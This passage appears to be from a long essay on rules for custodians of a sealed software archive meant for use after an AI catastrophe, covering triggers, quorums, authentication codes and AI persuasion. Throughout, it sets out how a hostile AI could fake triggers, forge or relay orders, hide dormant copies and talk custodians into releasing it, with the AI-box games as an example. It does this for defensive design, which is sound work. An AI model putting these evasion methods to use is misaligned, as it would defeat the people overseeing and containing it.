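A quorum rule sets how many custodians must agree to open an archive, but not on what grounds. The rules also need trigger conditions, which are facts chosen in advance that someone must establish before the custodians may act.

### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger for opening the archive can be a declaration by an authority, an observed state of the world, a lapse of contact or a date. A hostile AI might fake a trigger to get the archive opened, or suppress one to keep it shut. The methods in this table are inferred rather than taken from recorded attacks.

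| Trigger | How a hostile AI could fake it | How it could suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by an authority | Forge the order, or deceive the officials who give it | Block the message, or keep officials arguing about what happened |
| Observed state of the world | Feed false readings to instruments, or cause the damage itself | Make compromised systems seem to work normally |
| Lapse of contact | Jam or cut the channel | Imitate the senders after they have gone |
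| Date | Move the custodians' clocks forward | Move the clocks back |

A declaration relies on the people who should know the most, but someone must have the authority to make it. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 at least lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Future Society's *AI security policy* finds no US federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

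Custodians can observe some things without a computer, such as whether the taps still run. However, an AI that controlled a waterworks could shut it down to get the archive opened. The emergency would be real, but opening the archive might still be a mistake.

A lapse of contact is probably the easiest trigger to fake, because an attacker can jam a channel without knowing any codes. A date is the hardest to fake, because custodians can count days on paper. But a set date may not fall when the archive is needed, and an AI can wait for it. Dates therefore suit inspections and the release of old secrets better than emergencies.

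### How sure the custodians should be

Let p be the probability that the need is real and the site is safe. If the custodians keep the archive shut, their expected loss is p times the loss from staying shut. If they open it, their expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a wrongful opening. They should therefore open it when

p × (loss from staying shut) > (1 − p) × (loss from wrongful opening).

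If wrongly opening the archive is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it shut, the probability p that opening is justified must exceed 0.9 before it is opened. In general, if wrongly opening it is r times as bad, p must exceed r / (r + 1).

Both parts of p matter. Suppose the custodians are 95% sure that the need is real and 90% sure that, if it is, nobody is waiting at the site to tamper with the film. Then p is only 0.855, which is too low for them to open the archive yet.

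The harm from keeping the archive shut also depends on how long the custodians would wait before reconsidering. Suppose a wrongful opening would do 90 units of harm, and waiting one more day would do 1 unit because the city's waterworks can still run. Then p, the probability that opening is justified, must exceed 0.989 before the custodians open the archive. On the last day before the water stops, waiting might do 30 units of harm, which would lower the threshold to 0.75. A hostile AI could exploit the lower threshold by timing a forged order to arrive that day.

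Nobody can estimate p precisely during a catastrophe. The rule is useful mainly because people can agree on the size of the two losses beforehand, so the custodians only have to debate the evidence.

### Opening in stages

Custodians can decide separately whether to inspect the vault, copy material, use the copy on an isolated machine and, much later, reconnect. The loss ratios below are illustrative, and the quorums minimize expected harm at those ratios under the previous section's assumptions about seven custodians.

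| Step | Loss if wrongly done, compared with wrongly refused | p must exceed | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the vault and seals | 1/19 | 0.05 | 2 of 7 |
| Copy public material | Equal | 0.5 | 3 of 7 |
| Use the copy on an isolated machine | 9 times | 0.9 | 4 of 7 |
| Reconnect | 999 times | 0.999 | 5 of 7 |

Voting separately on each of the four steps lets the custodians require less certainty for inspecting the seals than for approving reconnection. With a single vote, they would either have to be 99.9% sure before anyone could inspect the seals or risk approving reconnection on evidence that justified only an inspection. Separate votes also give a custodian who believed a forged order a chance to reconsider at a vote a few days later.

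Each step can also produce evidence for deciding whether to take the next one. Suppose inspectors have found the site safe, but the custodians think it only 50% likely that the emergency is real. They copy the known-good firmware for the waterworks from the archive, and engineers compare it with what the pumps are running. If the emergency is real, the engineers have a 90% chance of finding unexplained changes, and if it isn't, a 5% chance. Finding changes raises the probability of a real emergency to about 95%, which is high enough to use the copy. Finding none lowers it to about 10%. An AI that wanted the archive opened could plant the changes, so finding them should raise the probability by less if such an AI could have reached the pumps.

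Gruetzemacher proposes something similar for containing an AI. Each harsher measure would need approval at a higher level, and the threshold for using it would be roughly proportional to the damage the measure itself would do.

The custodians' quorum for reconnection covers only the archive's own machines. Once a copy leaves the vault, whoever has it can connect it to any system, so the people who run the networks would need a matching rule.

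### Perimeter and the automatic trigger

Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it as almost fully automatic once the general staff had activated it. A small team performed mechanical tasks, and electronic devices checked for nuclear explosions and a break in communications, then composed and sent the launch order.

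Podvig (2025) disagrees in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but it had too little support from the leadership and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Blair relied on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, so the disagreement may partly be about the difference between what the system could do and what its operators allowed it to do.

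In Podvig's account, launch authority moved in stages. In peacetime, the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After a credible alarm, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that made a launch order possible and authorized a reserve command post to give one. The reserve post first had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that the leadership and the central command post were gone. Because the preliminary command launched nothing, the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high".

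An archive could copy this arrangement. A government that feared a catastrophe could authorize local custodians to decide whether to open the archive if they later lost contact with the government. Losing contact would transfer the decision to the custodians but would not automatically open the archive.

Perimeter also shows the limits of requiring several triggers at once. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, points out that the person in the bunker would know little beyond what the system reported. A terrorist's nuclear bomb or a meteorite near Moscow could look like an American attack if communications failed at about the same time. In 1990, American satellites registered an asteroid exploding over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Department of Defense took months to establish what it was. An asteroid is very unlikely to coincide with a communications failure, but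 Barrett notes that a third country such as China might well attack Moscow and its communications together. Requiring two triggers therefore protects against accidents much better than against an adversary who knows the triggers.

### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. Visual data from the satellite did not confirm a launch, an attack without warning seemed unlikely, and a real attack would not have used so few missiles. Petrov also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

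Petrov's judgment and the staged procedure both guarded against nuclear war. Petrov is usually credited with preventing one, but Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", because officers above Petrov would probably have recognized the error anyway, and the most they could have done in response was send the preliminary command.

Petrov's case favors human triggers, since a machine that acted on its own alarm would have been wrong. It also suggests that human custodians need some evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm. A custodian in a sealed vault with one screen would be much less able than Petrov to tell whether an alarm was false.

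Skepticism can lead people to ignore a real alarm. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centers, and only one obeyed. The others were right, but because no real attack ever came, nobody knows how many of them would have dismissed a genuine order. An archive whose custodians had sat through years of false alarms might stay shut when people needed it.

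### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain's arrangement relies on a submarine commander to interpret a loss of contact. Each prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of four nuclear-armed submarines, and each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. A commander who suspects that the British state has been destroyed makes a series of checks before opening the letter. Business Insider quotes the historian Peter Hennessy as saying that failing to receive the BBC's *Today* program for a few days is "the ultimate test".

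The wait matters because radio stations go silent for ordinary reasons. The BBC's Radio 4 once went off the air for 15 minutes, which reportedly put the Navy on alert, according to New Statesman.

The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* lists possible instructions, including to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join the US Navy's command or to use the commander's own judgment. These details are hard to confirm. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the defense ministry said it held no information on the options.

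An archive could keep similar letters in a safe, where an AI without access to the safe could not alter them. But the writer has to guess the circumstances, which is presumably why one of the options leaves the choice to the commander. The radio test is also less reliable now. A hostile AI might be able to generate a plausible morning news program long after the BBC had gone, so custodians would need a sign of life that is harder to imitate, such as a visit from someone they know.

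### Custodians who are dead or unreachable

Cryptocurrency gives some idea of how often people lose access to what they are guarding. *Paralysis Proofs*, by Zhang, Daian and colleagues, cites estimates that lost keys had made about 4 million bitcoins permanently inaccessible, while thieves had taken over 980,000 from exchanges. The second figure leaves out thefts elsewhere, but lost access is clearly no rarer than theft.

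One solution is a quorum that shrinks only when a custodian is provably unavailable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must all sign. If Alice disappears, the others post a public challenge to her. If she doesn't answer within a set time, Bob and Carol can act without her. Bob and Carol could abuse this by cutting off Alice's connection and then reporting her missing. The challenge therefore goes on a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers copy, which makes her reply very difficult to block.

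Lowering the number of custodians needed to open an archive after one dies can be unsafe, even when the rule is applied honestly. Suppose an archive has four custodians and opening it requires a majority of three. One dies, and the survivors now require only a majority of those left, which is two. An attacker who had corrupted two of the original four could not open the archive before the death but can now, and so has a reason to kill an honest custodian. Zhang and colleagues would keep the requirement at three, so that any survivor can veto opening the archive, but one more death would then lock it permanently.

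A blockchain needs a network, which an archive's custodians may have lost or stopped trusting. They could instead check on a missing custodian by sending two people to the person's home, posting notices at agreed places and waiting 60 days. A hostile AI could lure a custodian away to lower the quorum, or forge messages from a dead one to keep it high.

A simpler rule lowers the quorum over time. If a 5-of-7 rule became 3-of-7 after 60 days, the chance that the archive could not be opened would fall from 15% to 0.5%, using the previous section's figures. The chance that enough custodians were corrupt to meet the quorum would rise about 600-fold, to 0.4%. This trade-off could be good for copying public software but much too risky for reconnection.

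Secret sharing alone cannot let fewer custodians open the archive after 60 days, because rebuilding the key always takes five shares. One solution is to make nine shares instead of seven and give the extra two to a separate institution, which releases them only after the 60 days. Three custodians could then rebuild the key by combining their shares with those two. People should count the days rather than leave it to a computer, because even the protected area inside a processor has no trustworthy clock, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

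Naming a deputy for each custodian avoids the need to lower the quorum. It also doubles the number of people an attacker can try to corrupt, so deputies should have no access until their custodian has failed to answer a challenge.

### The root key's emergency bypass

The operator of the internet's root key has written down what its staff may do when the normal quorum fails. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), issued in October of that year, defines three disasters:

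- In a signing disaster, neither site can hold a standard ceremony before the existing signatures expire.
- In a compromise disaster, someone has stolen the private key or worked it out.
- In a lost-key disaster, equipment or a facility has failed beyond repair and nobody can reach the key.

A problem that staff can fix or reschedule in time does not justify drilling open the crypto officers' deposit boxes. If the officers cannot come but a site is accessible, staff must first look for another date. If there is time, they can ask the officers to courier their keys in tamper-evident packaging. Staff may drill the boxes only if the keys are not there and the signatures would otherwise expire. They film the event, sign statements about what happened and check that the hashes match before generating new signatures. Once enough officers can travel again, PTI holds an extraordinary ceremony and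 gives them new keys.

If neither site is accessible, staff make a temporary root key in a device elsewhere and publish it for the world's computers to trust. If the root key is stolen, staff destroy the old key if possible and make a new one. If it is lost, the share holders help rebuild it from its backup, or staff make a temporary key if the share holders are unavailable.

An attacker could try to cause these conditions. A ceremony needs three of a site's seven officers, so stopping it at both sites by keeping officers away would mean blocking at least five at each, or ten people. The attacker would also have to block them for weeks, because PTI schedules ceremonies more than a month before anyone needs the signatures. An AI that could cancel flights and fake family emergencies might keep the officers away for a few days, but a month would be much harder, and closing both buildings might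 be easier.

Even then, the attacker would not have the key. The bypass removes the outside officers, so the attacker has fewer people to corrupt, but staff still have to check the request they are signing. A bigger weakness is that PTI's own security team is responsible for identifying the disaster, and nobody outside has to confirm that the officers really can't come.

An archive should follow the same order, with custodians trying to reschedule before they send keys, and sending keys before anyone drills. It should be more cautious about what a bypass allows, because the only known-good copy of a compiler can't be replaced the way PTI can replace a root key. A bypass should allow only reading and copying, and only after someone outside the archive confirms that the custodians are missing.

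### When officials cannot agree on the cause

A declaration may come late because officials disagree about what they are declaring. In the RAND role-play about a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents, Smith and colleagues did not tell the players at first who was responsible. The players argued about this in all four runs because the responses they favored for each possible culprit were incompatible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but if an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

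The players took a week of game time to learn whether a hostile AI was at work, so custodians who needed a declaration of this would have waited at least that long. A real investigation might take longer, especially if the AI planted evidence against China.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found a similar problem among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their scenario, criminals used an AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Neither set of exercises compared groups with and without agreed triggers, so they do not show how much time a trigger would save.

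The RAND players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Inspecting an archive and copying public software from it would also qualify. The loss of trustworthy software in essential systems should therefore be enough to trigger those steps, even if the culprit is unknown. The safety of reconnection, however, depends heavily on whether an AI is still active.

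Triggers can also be too elaborate. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve other countries. If opening an archive required eight findings, and officials had an independent 95% chance of making each one in time, they would have only a 66% chance of making all eight in time.

### Who may declare the danger over

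Declaring the danger over is harder than declaring an emergency, because the evidence for it is that searches have found nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostile AI has survived somewhere, and each search has an 80% chance of finding it if it has. After one search finds nothing, the chance that it survives is still 17%. After five independent searches find nothing, the chance is about 0.03%, low enough for the 99.9% confidence in the table above. But an AI that can hide from one search may be able to hide from the next in the same way, in which case the four later searches add little evidence.

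People would also be under great pressure to reconnect. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably stay hidden and that people would be tempted to restore the networks. Announcing that the danger was over could reactivate a dormant copy set to monitor the news. Gruetzemacher recommends running restarted computers in a diagnostic "safe mode" until investigators have verified that the threat is gone.

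The framework does not name a person or body that should make this decision for an archive. The government that declared the emergency is a poor choice to end it alone, because everyone the shutdown is hurting will be pressing it to do so, and the AI may be too. A safer arrangement would require the government's consent, a finding by investigators using known-good equipment, and a separate vote by the custodians' reconnection quorum, so that any of the three could prevent reconnection.

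The ban on reconnection could leave the archive's machines disconnected for years. That would be a hardship, but a tolerable one if people could keep using copies on isolated machines. The ban should not expire on a set date, because an AI that had survived containment would only have to wait until then.

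## Checking that an order is real when voices and messages can be forged

Several triggers in an archive's rules depend on a message from someone the custodians cannot see. Authentication checks that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has changed it. For urgent messages, people have usually relied on recognizing a voice or a face, but AI can now imitate both.

### Recognizing a voice or a face

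In early 2024, an employee of the British engineering company Arup joined a video call in Hong Kong with AI imitations that looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling £20 million, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*. The call resembled a quorum because several people seemed to support the request, but the fraudsters controlled all of them.

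A second channel doesn't help if the attacker controls that one too. ITPro reports that the Italian private bank Fideuram lost $108 million in 2026 after a WhatsApp message impersonating the group's chief executive and then a phone call imitating a lawyer's voice.

Fraudsters have also imitated the kind of official who might order an archive opened. In May 2025, the FBI warned of AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior US officials, according to Avatier's *Deepfake voice*. The next month, someone imitated the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A State Department cable described the campaign, which an American official called unsuccessful. Senior officials' voices are easy to clone because hours of their speech are public, and a clone may need only a few seconds of audio.

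The largest listening study so far suggests that people cannot reliably tell real voices from fake ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game in which they decided whether each clip was real or fake. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial voice services. They correctly identified 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. People had begun to distrust genuine speech, though they had hardly become worse at spotting fakes.

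Suppose a custodian judged voices as accurately as players judged commercial ones, obeyed every order that sounded real, and refused the rest. About 39% of forged orders would succeed, and 36% of genuine ones would fail. If half of all orders were genuine, an order that sounded real would have only a 62% chance of being genuine. The previous section's example required 90% before anyone used a copy from the archive.

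Those players heard strangers, whereas a custodian might know the minister's voice well, but familiarity may not help much. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an experiment with voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and they recognized a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Other results vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used scam calls, found accuracy of 37.5%, worse than guessing. That figure is a very rough estimate because the study had only 22 participants, but even those with phishing training misjudged an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips. Practice with immediate feedback helped in Müller and Choong's game,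 where accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15, then leveled off.

Software does better, at least on familiar fakes. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but 83.7% on speech from systems that work like language models. Detectors tend to do poorly on speech from systems not covered in their training. A hostile AI could test its cloned voices against the same detector before calling, and the custodians would need to run the detector on a computer they know is uncompromised.

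### Confirming a hash by telephone

The procedures for the internet's root key still allow participants to rely partly on recognizing a voice. Before a key ceremony, Verisign sends a file of keys for signing. Under the 2022 procedure, a Verisign representative whom the participants know may confirm the file by reading out its hash in person or over a speakerphone.

IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a March 2024 revision of that procedure. The practice statement that the procedure implements, which PTI reissued in April 2025, still allows staff to confirm the hash by phone, fax or any other available method. IANA's October 2025 policy also accepts confirmation from "recognized representatives" outside the channel that carried the file. Telephone confirmation was therefore still allowed well after voice cloning became cheap.

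*Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) describes a stricter ceremony. A representative shows identification and proof of employment. The signing computer displays the file's hash as 32 ordinary words, one for every two characters, starting in one case with "ringbolt", "sardonic" and "preshrunk". The representative reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the words on the screen. Words are easier to hear correctly than strings of letters and digits, but they don't help identify the speaker.

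A cloned voice alone would not normally get a false file signed, because the signing computer also checks for proof linking the new file to the previous one. If that proof is missing, staff can override the check after confirming the file by phone or another separate method. A forged call would therefore be most dangerous when the link was already broken, and an attacker might try to break it. Whenever an automatic check fails, an archive should require a representative to appear in person or use a prearranged code.

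### Codes prepared in advance

American missile crews verify a launch order by checking a code, so they do not have to recognize the person who sent it. They keep sealed authenticators, which are cards with preprinted codes, in a safe with two locks, one for each officer. When an order arrives, the officers break open the matching card and compare its code with the one in the order. The president carries a separate card of codes, nicknamed the biscuit, to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon.

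The seal keeps the crew from learning the code early, and a broken seal on an unused card is a sign that someone may have copied the code. An archive could have a separate sealed code for each operation, so that an attacker who stole the code for copying public software could not use it to order a reconnection.

Another method is challenge and response, in which the recipient asks a question that only the real sender can answer. A Ferrari executive improvised one in 2024 during a call from someone posing as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Fortune (2024) reported that the voice was convincing, down to the southern Italian accent. The executive asked the caller to name a book that Vigna had recently recommended. The caller could not, and the company was not harmed.

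A hostile AI that had read Vigna's email might have known which book was meant. A paper codebook avoids this because its answers are random. The custodian picks an unused line, say 212, and the sender must reply with the five digits printed there. Both sides then cross out the line. Someone without the codebook has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the digits.

An attacker can defeat challenge and response without guessing the answer, because nothing connects the answer to the order. The attacker could phone a custodian in a minister's voice while phoning the real minister in the custodian's voice. When the custodian asks for line 212, the attacker tells the minister that this is a routine test, asks for the same line and passes on the answer. The custodian hears the right digits, which show only that the minister was reachable, and opens the archive on an order that the minister never gave.

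### Couriers and meetings in person

Codebooks have to reach both sides without anyone copying them, so they need couriers. The root key's operator has rules for moving key material between its two sites. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, couriers must already hold a trusted role, should not travel together, and must all check the tamper-evident bags on arrival. The October 2025 policy adds that if anyone loses track of a package on the way, the operator must treat the keys inside as compromised and never use them. If a package contains shares of a temporary key, the operator divides them so that no single courier can rebuild the key.

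An archive could easily follow the rule about lost packages before a catastrophe, when someone can print another codebook. Afterward there may be no replacement, and a hostile AI might get a whole set of codes discarded by delaying the train that carries them. Custodians could guard against this by keeping a second codebook, delivered years earlier by a different route.

Couriers can also carry the order itself. This avoids the network but makes the courier a target, and custodians can trust a sealed letter only as far as they can recognize the seal and the courier. Sending two couriers with the same order on different routes would be better, because an attacker would have to replace both letters with matching forgeries.

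Meeting in person is the slowest method and the hardest to forge. It helps most when the people have met before. A stranger with a ministry badge may be an honest person whom an AI has hired or misled, and the badge could come from a compromised printing system. PTI checks the identity of new trusted staff face to face, using documents such as passports. Archive custodians could do the same with the officials entitled to give them orders, and meet again whenever either side replaces someone.

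### A code that depends on the order

A one-time authentication code fixes the weakness in challenge and response by making the answer depend on the order. Each line of the codebook contains two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*. Each possible order has a number, *m*. The sender calculates a tag and sends it with the order:

tag = *a* × *m* + *b* (modulo 101)

Suppose *a* is 17, *b* is 42, and order 7 means "copy the waterworks firmware". Then 17 × 7 + 42 is 161, which leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 101, so the tag is 60. The custodian looks up the same line, repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if its tag is 60.

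Now suppose that an attacker intercepts the message and wants to change the order to 8, which means "destroy the reference copy". The attacker knows that order 7 goes with tag 60. This does not reveal *a*, because every value of *a* has exactly one value of *b* that fits:

| Possible *a* | The *b* that fits | Correct tag for order 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 53 | 61 |
| 2 | 46 | 62 |
| 17 | 42 | 77 |
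| 100 | 67 | 59 |

The correct tag for order 8 is 60 plus *a*, again modulo 101. All 101 values of *a* are equally likely, so all 101 tags are too, and an altered order has a 1 in 101 chance of passing. More computing power does not improve the attacker's odds, because the intercepted message contains no information about *a*. Secret sharing has the same kind of guarantee.

The modulus has to be prime. If it were 100, an attacker could change the order number by 50, and the correct tag would stay the same if *a* was even and change by 50 if *a* was odd. The attacker could then guess the correct tag half the time.

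The prime also has to be large, because a 1 in 101 chance is too high when an attacker can keep guessing. With the prime 1,000,003, the chance is about one in a million, and a person can still do the arithmetic with a pencil. Each guess has to go to a custodian, who could discard a codebook line after ten wrong tags, leaving the attacker a chance of about 1 in 100,000. An attacker could still use up the codebook by sending many false orders, so custodians should insist on a courier after repeated failures. An electronic lock that accepted unlimited guesses would need a much larger prime, such as 2¹²⁷ − 1, which has 39 digits.

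The sender must never use a line twice. If the sender used the same *a* and *b* for order 10, the tag would be 10. The attacker would then know that raising the order number by 3 changes the tag from 60 to 10, which is the same as adding 51 modulo 101. Three times *a* is therefore 51, so *a* is 17 and *b* is 42. With both numbers, the attacker could authenticate any order.

One-time codes have a drawback for a quorum because the sender and custodian hold the same numbers. A custodian can therefore forge an order, and nobody can prove afterward which of them calculated the tag. If each custodian has a different codebook, a dishonest custodian can forge only orders addressed to themselves. The sender must then calculate seven tags for seven custodians, which is tolerable for an order that may come once in a lifetime.

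### Why digital signatures are less certain

Digital signatures need no shared secret, so an archive could print its public key in thousands of books. But an attacker could then try to compute the private key from the public one. Signatures are considered secure because people believe this would take too long, but nobody has proved it for any signature method in use.

The internet's root key uses RSA, which fails if someone can find the prime factors of a very large number. ICANN (2026) proposes replacing RSA with ECDSA, which relies on a different mathematical problem, though a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve both. The change has been slow. In 2021 a review recommended planning for it, in 2024 ICANN studied the options, and the proposal came two years later. Nobody can update a signature on film stored in a mine, so an archive should sign its contents with at least two unrelated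 methods from the start and also keep printed hashes.

A signature method that nobody has broken may still be easy to break. Rainbow, which was designed to resist quantum computers, reached the final round of NIST's competition for new standards. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) then described an attack that finds the secret key for one proposed version in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop.

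NIST did not include Rainbow among the methods it selected in July 2022. A hostile AI that found a similar flaw in a method already in use would have strong reason to hide it, and custodians would go on accepting forged signatures.

Hash-based signatures depend on much less. To sign one answer, the sender chooses two long random numbers, one for "open" and one for "stay shut", and publishes the hash of each. To order an opening, the sender reveals the first number, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A forger would have to find a number that produces the same hash. Signing a whole file takes 256 such pairs, one for each bit of the file's own hash. The sender can safely use each set only once, because signatures on two files would reveal both numbers in many pairs, and an attacker could combine them to sign a third file.

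In 2024, NIST standardized SLH-DSA, a more elaborate hash-based method that lets one public key cover a practically unlimited number of signatures. Its security still depends on the unproved assumption that its hash function is hard to reverse. But every signature method needs some function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so hash-based signatures require very few assumptions beyond that minimum.

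### What a faster way to solve hard problems would change

A better general method for solving hard puzzles could weaken many kinds of signature at once. The standard example is 3-SAT, in which the solver must set many true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes exponential time, because each extra variable doubles the work.

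An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to break a signature. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of the square root of the number of variables, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Mathematicians have known faster-than-exponential ways to factor numbers for decades, and RSA uses long keys to keep those methods too slow.

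The same applies to hash-based signatures. An attacker could translate the search for a forged number into 3-SAT, but the translation would have tens of thousands of variables. With that many variables, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially may still take longer than trying every possible 256-bit number.

The P versus NP question, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open. If the answer were yes and someone found a fast enough method, every signature scheme would fail, including the hash-based ones. A proof that the answer is no would not show that any particular signature scheme is safe, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases people use.

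One-time codes would remain secure in either case. Custodians could reasonably use them for the few orders that could do irreversible harm, and use signatures for files and routine messages, where convenience matters more. Custodians who doubt even the hashes can compare two copies of a file in full, which doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

### RAND's example of Alice, Bob and AIvan

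In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a similar progression, in which an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a defense each time. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment to stop it leaking radio signals, switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad made from true randomness.

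A one-time pad adds a fresh secret number to each part of a message. If the order is 7 and the pad number is 58, Alice sends 65. Bob subtracts 58 and gets 7. AIvan sees 65 but learns nothing about the order, because each of the 101 possible orders would produce 65 with exactly one pad number. The pad has to be as long as everything Alice will ever send, and someone has to deliver it beforehand. These requirements make one-time pads impractical for most communication, but they suit an archive's orders, which are short and rare.

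The pad hides a message without authenticating it. If AIvan guesses that the order is 7, it can change 65 to 66, and Bob will decrypt the result as 8. In the codebook above, that changes an order to copy firmware into an order to destroy the reference copy. Alice therefore needs to send the tag too, which with the numbers already used means sending 65 and 60. AIvan could not read the order and would have only a 1 in 101 chance of altering it successfully. For an archive, the tag matters more than the pad, since a hostile AI does more harm by inventing an order than by learning of a genuine one.

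RAND's example is a thought experiment, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that such limits could restrain a superintelligent AI. They expect the defenses to slow AIvan down and make it easier to detect, but not to provide perfect protection. The mathematics of the pad is certain, but people still have to generate the numbers, print them and keep them hidden. Custodians could roll dice for the numbers and copy them out by hand so that no computer handled them, though a camera in the room would still defeat the scheme by recording them.

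### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to become a missile launch officer, asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The sealed authenticators could show that the order had come through the proper channel, but not that the president was sane. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this, removed Hering from the course, and eventually forced him out of the service.

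A correct tag shows that someone with the codebook approved this exact order, but the minister who approved it may have believed a false report, acted under threat, or lacked the legal power to give it. Every method described here has this gap.

The Air Force's position makes some sense for nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing that crews will launch within minutes. An archive's custodians usually have days to act, and their obedience doesn't need to deter anyone. So they can ask Hering's question, and the rules can help them answer parts of it.

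Legality is the easiest part to check. The rulebook can list which office may order which operation, so if a ministry may only request copies, custodians can refuse its order to destroy a reference copy. To find out whether the sender has been deceived, custodians can require every order to state the trigger condition, the evidence for it and who observed that evidence directly. An order based entirely on computer reports deserves less trust than one based on the account of an engineer who saw the failed pumps. Custodians will find it hardest to tell from a distance whether the sender is acting freely, and duress signals help only if the sender can and will use them.

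Letting custodians judge an order also gives a hostile AI a chance to manipulate them. The rules should therefore let custodians use their judgment to stop or delay an authenticated order, but never to act without a required code, except to inspect the vault or copy public material. An attacker could still try to persuade custodians that a genuine order is unlawful, but under a 4-of-7 rule it would have to convince four of them to block the order.

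## Protecting custodians from persuasion by an AI

A hostile AI does not need to forge an order if it can convince someone to give or carry out a real one. It might persuade a custodian that opening, altering or reconnecting the archive is right, or persuade the minister who holds the matching codebook to order it. The minister's order would have the correct codes and pass every check in the previous section.

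### What the AI would have to do

The AI might be able to persuade custodians without lying. If the waterworks are failing, it can describe the deaths accurately but leave out that it caused them, or that a dormant copy of it is waiting on the network the custodians would reconnect. A custodian who checked each statement would find them all true.

An AI's argument may also reach a custodian through someone the custodian trusts. An engineer who has spent weeks discussing repairs with an AI posing as a helpful colleague abroad may sincerely conclude that the custodians must open the archive. Questioning the engineer would not expose the AI, because the engineer believes the colleague is human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, people in live text chats judged the AI model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a suitable persona.

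An AI could also keep an archive shut by persuading enough custodians to wait for better evidence. This may be easier than persuading them to open it, because waiting breaks no rule and custodians already lean toward caution.

### The AI-box games

The best-known evidence that an AI could persuade a guard to release it comes from a role-playing game. Some people argued that a very capable AI would be harmless on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, answered that it would persuade them to let it out. In 2002 he played the AI in private text chats with two people who doubted this, each of whom played the gatekeeper. Each game lasted at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would owe them $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

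Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later players. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can resist in any way, including by dropping out of character. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

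Both gatekeepers in the 2002 games let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage, after an earlier loss, won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage went on to lose two more games. Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should normally win and AI victories were rare exceptions. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later loss by a gatekeeper.

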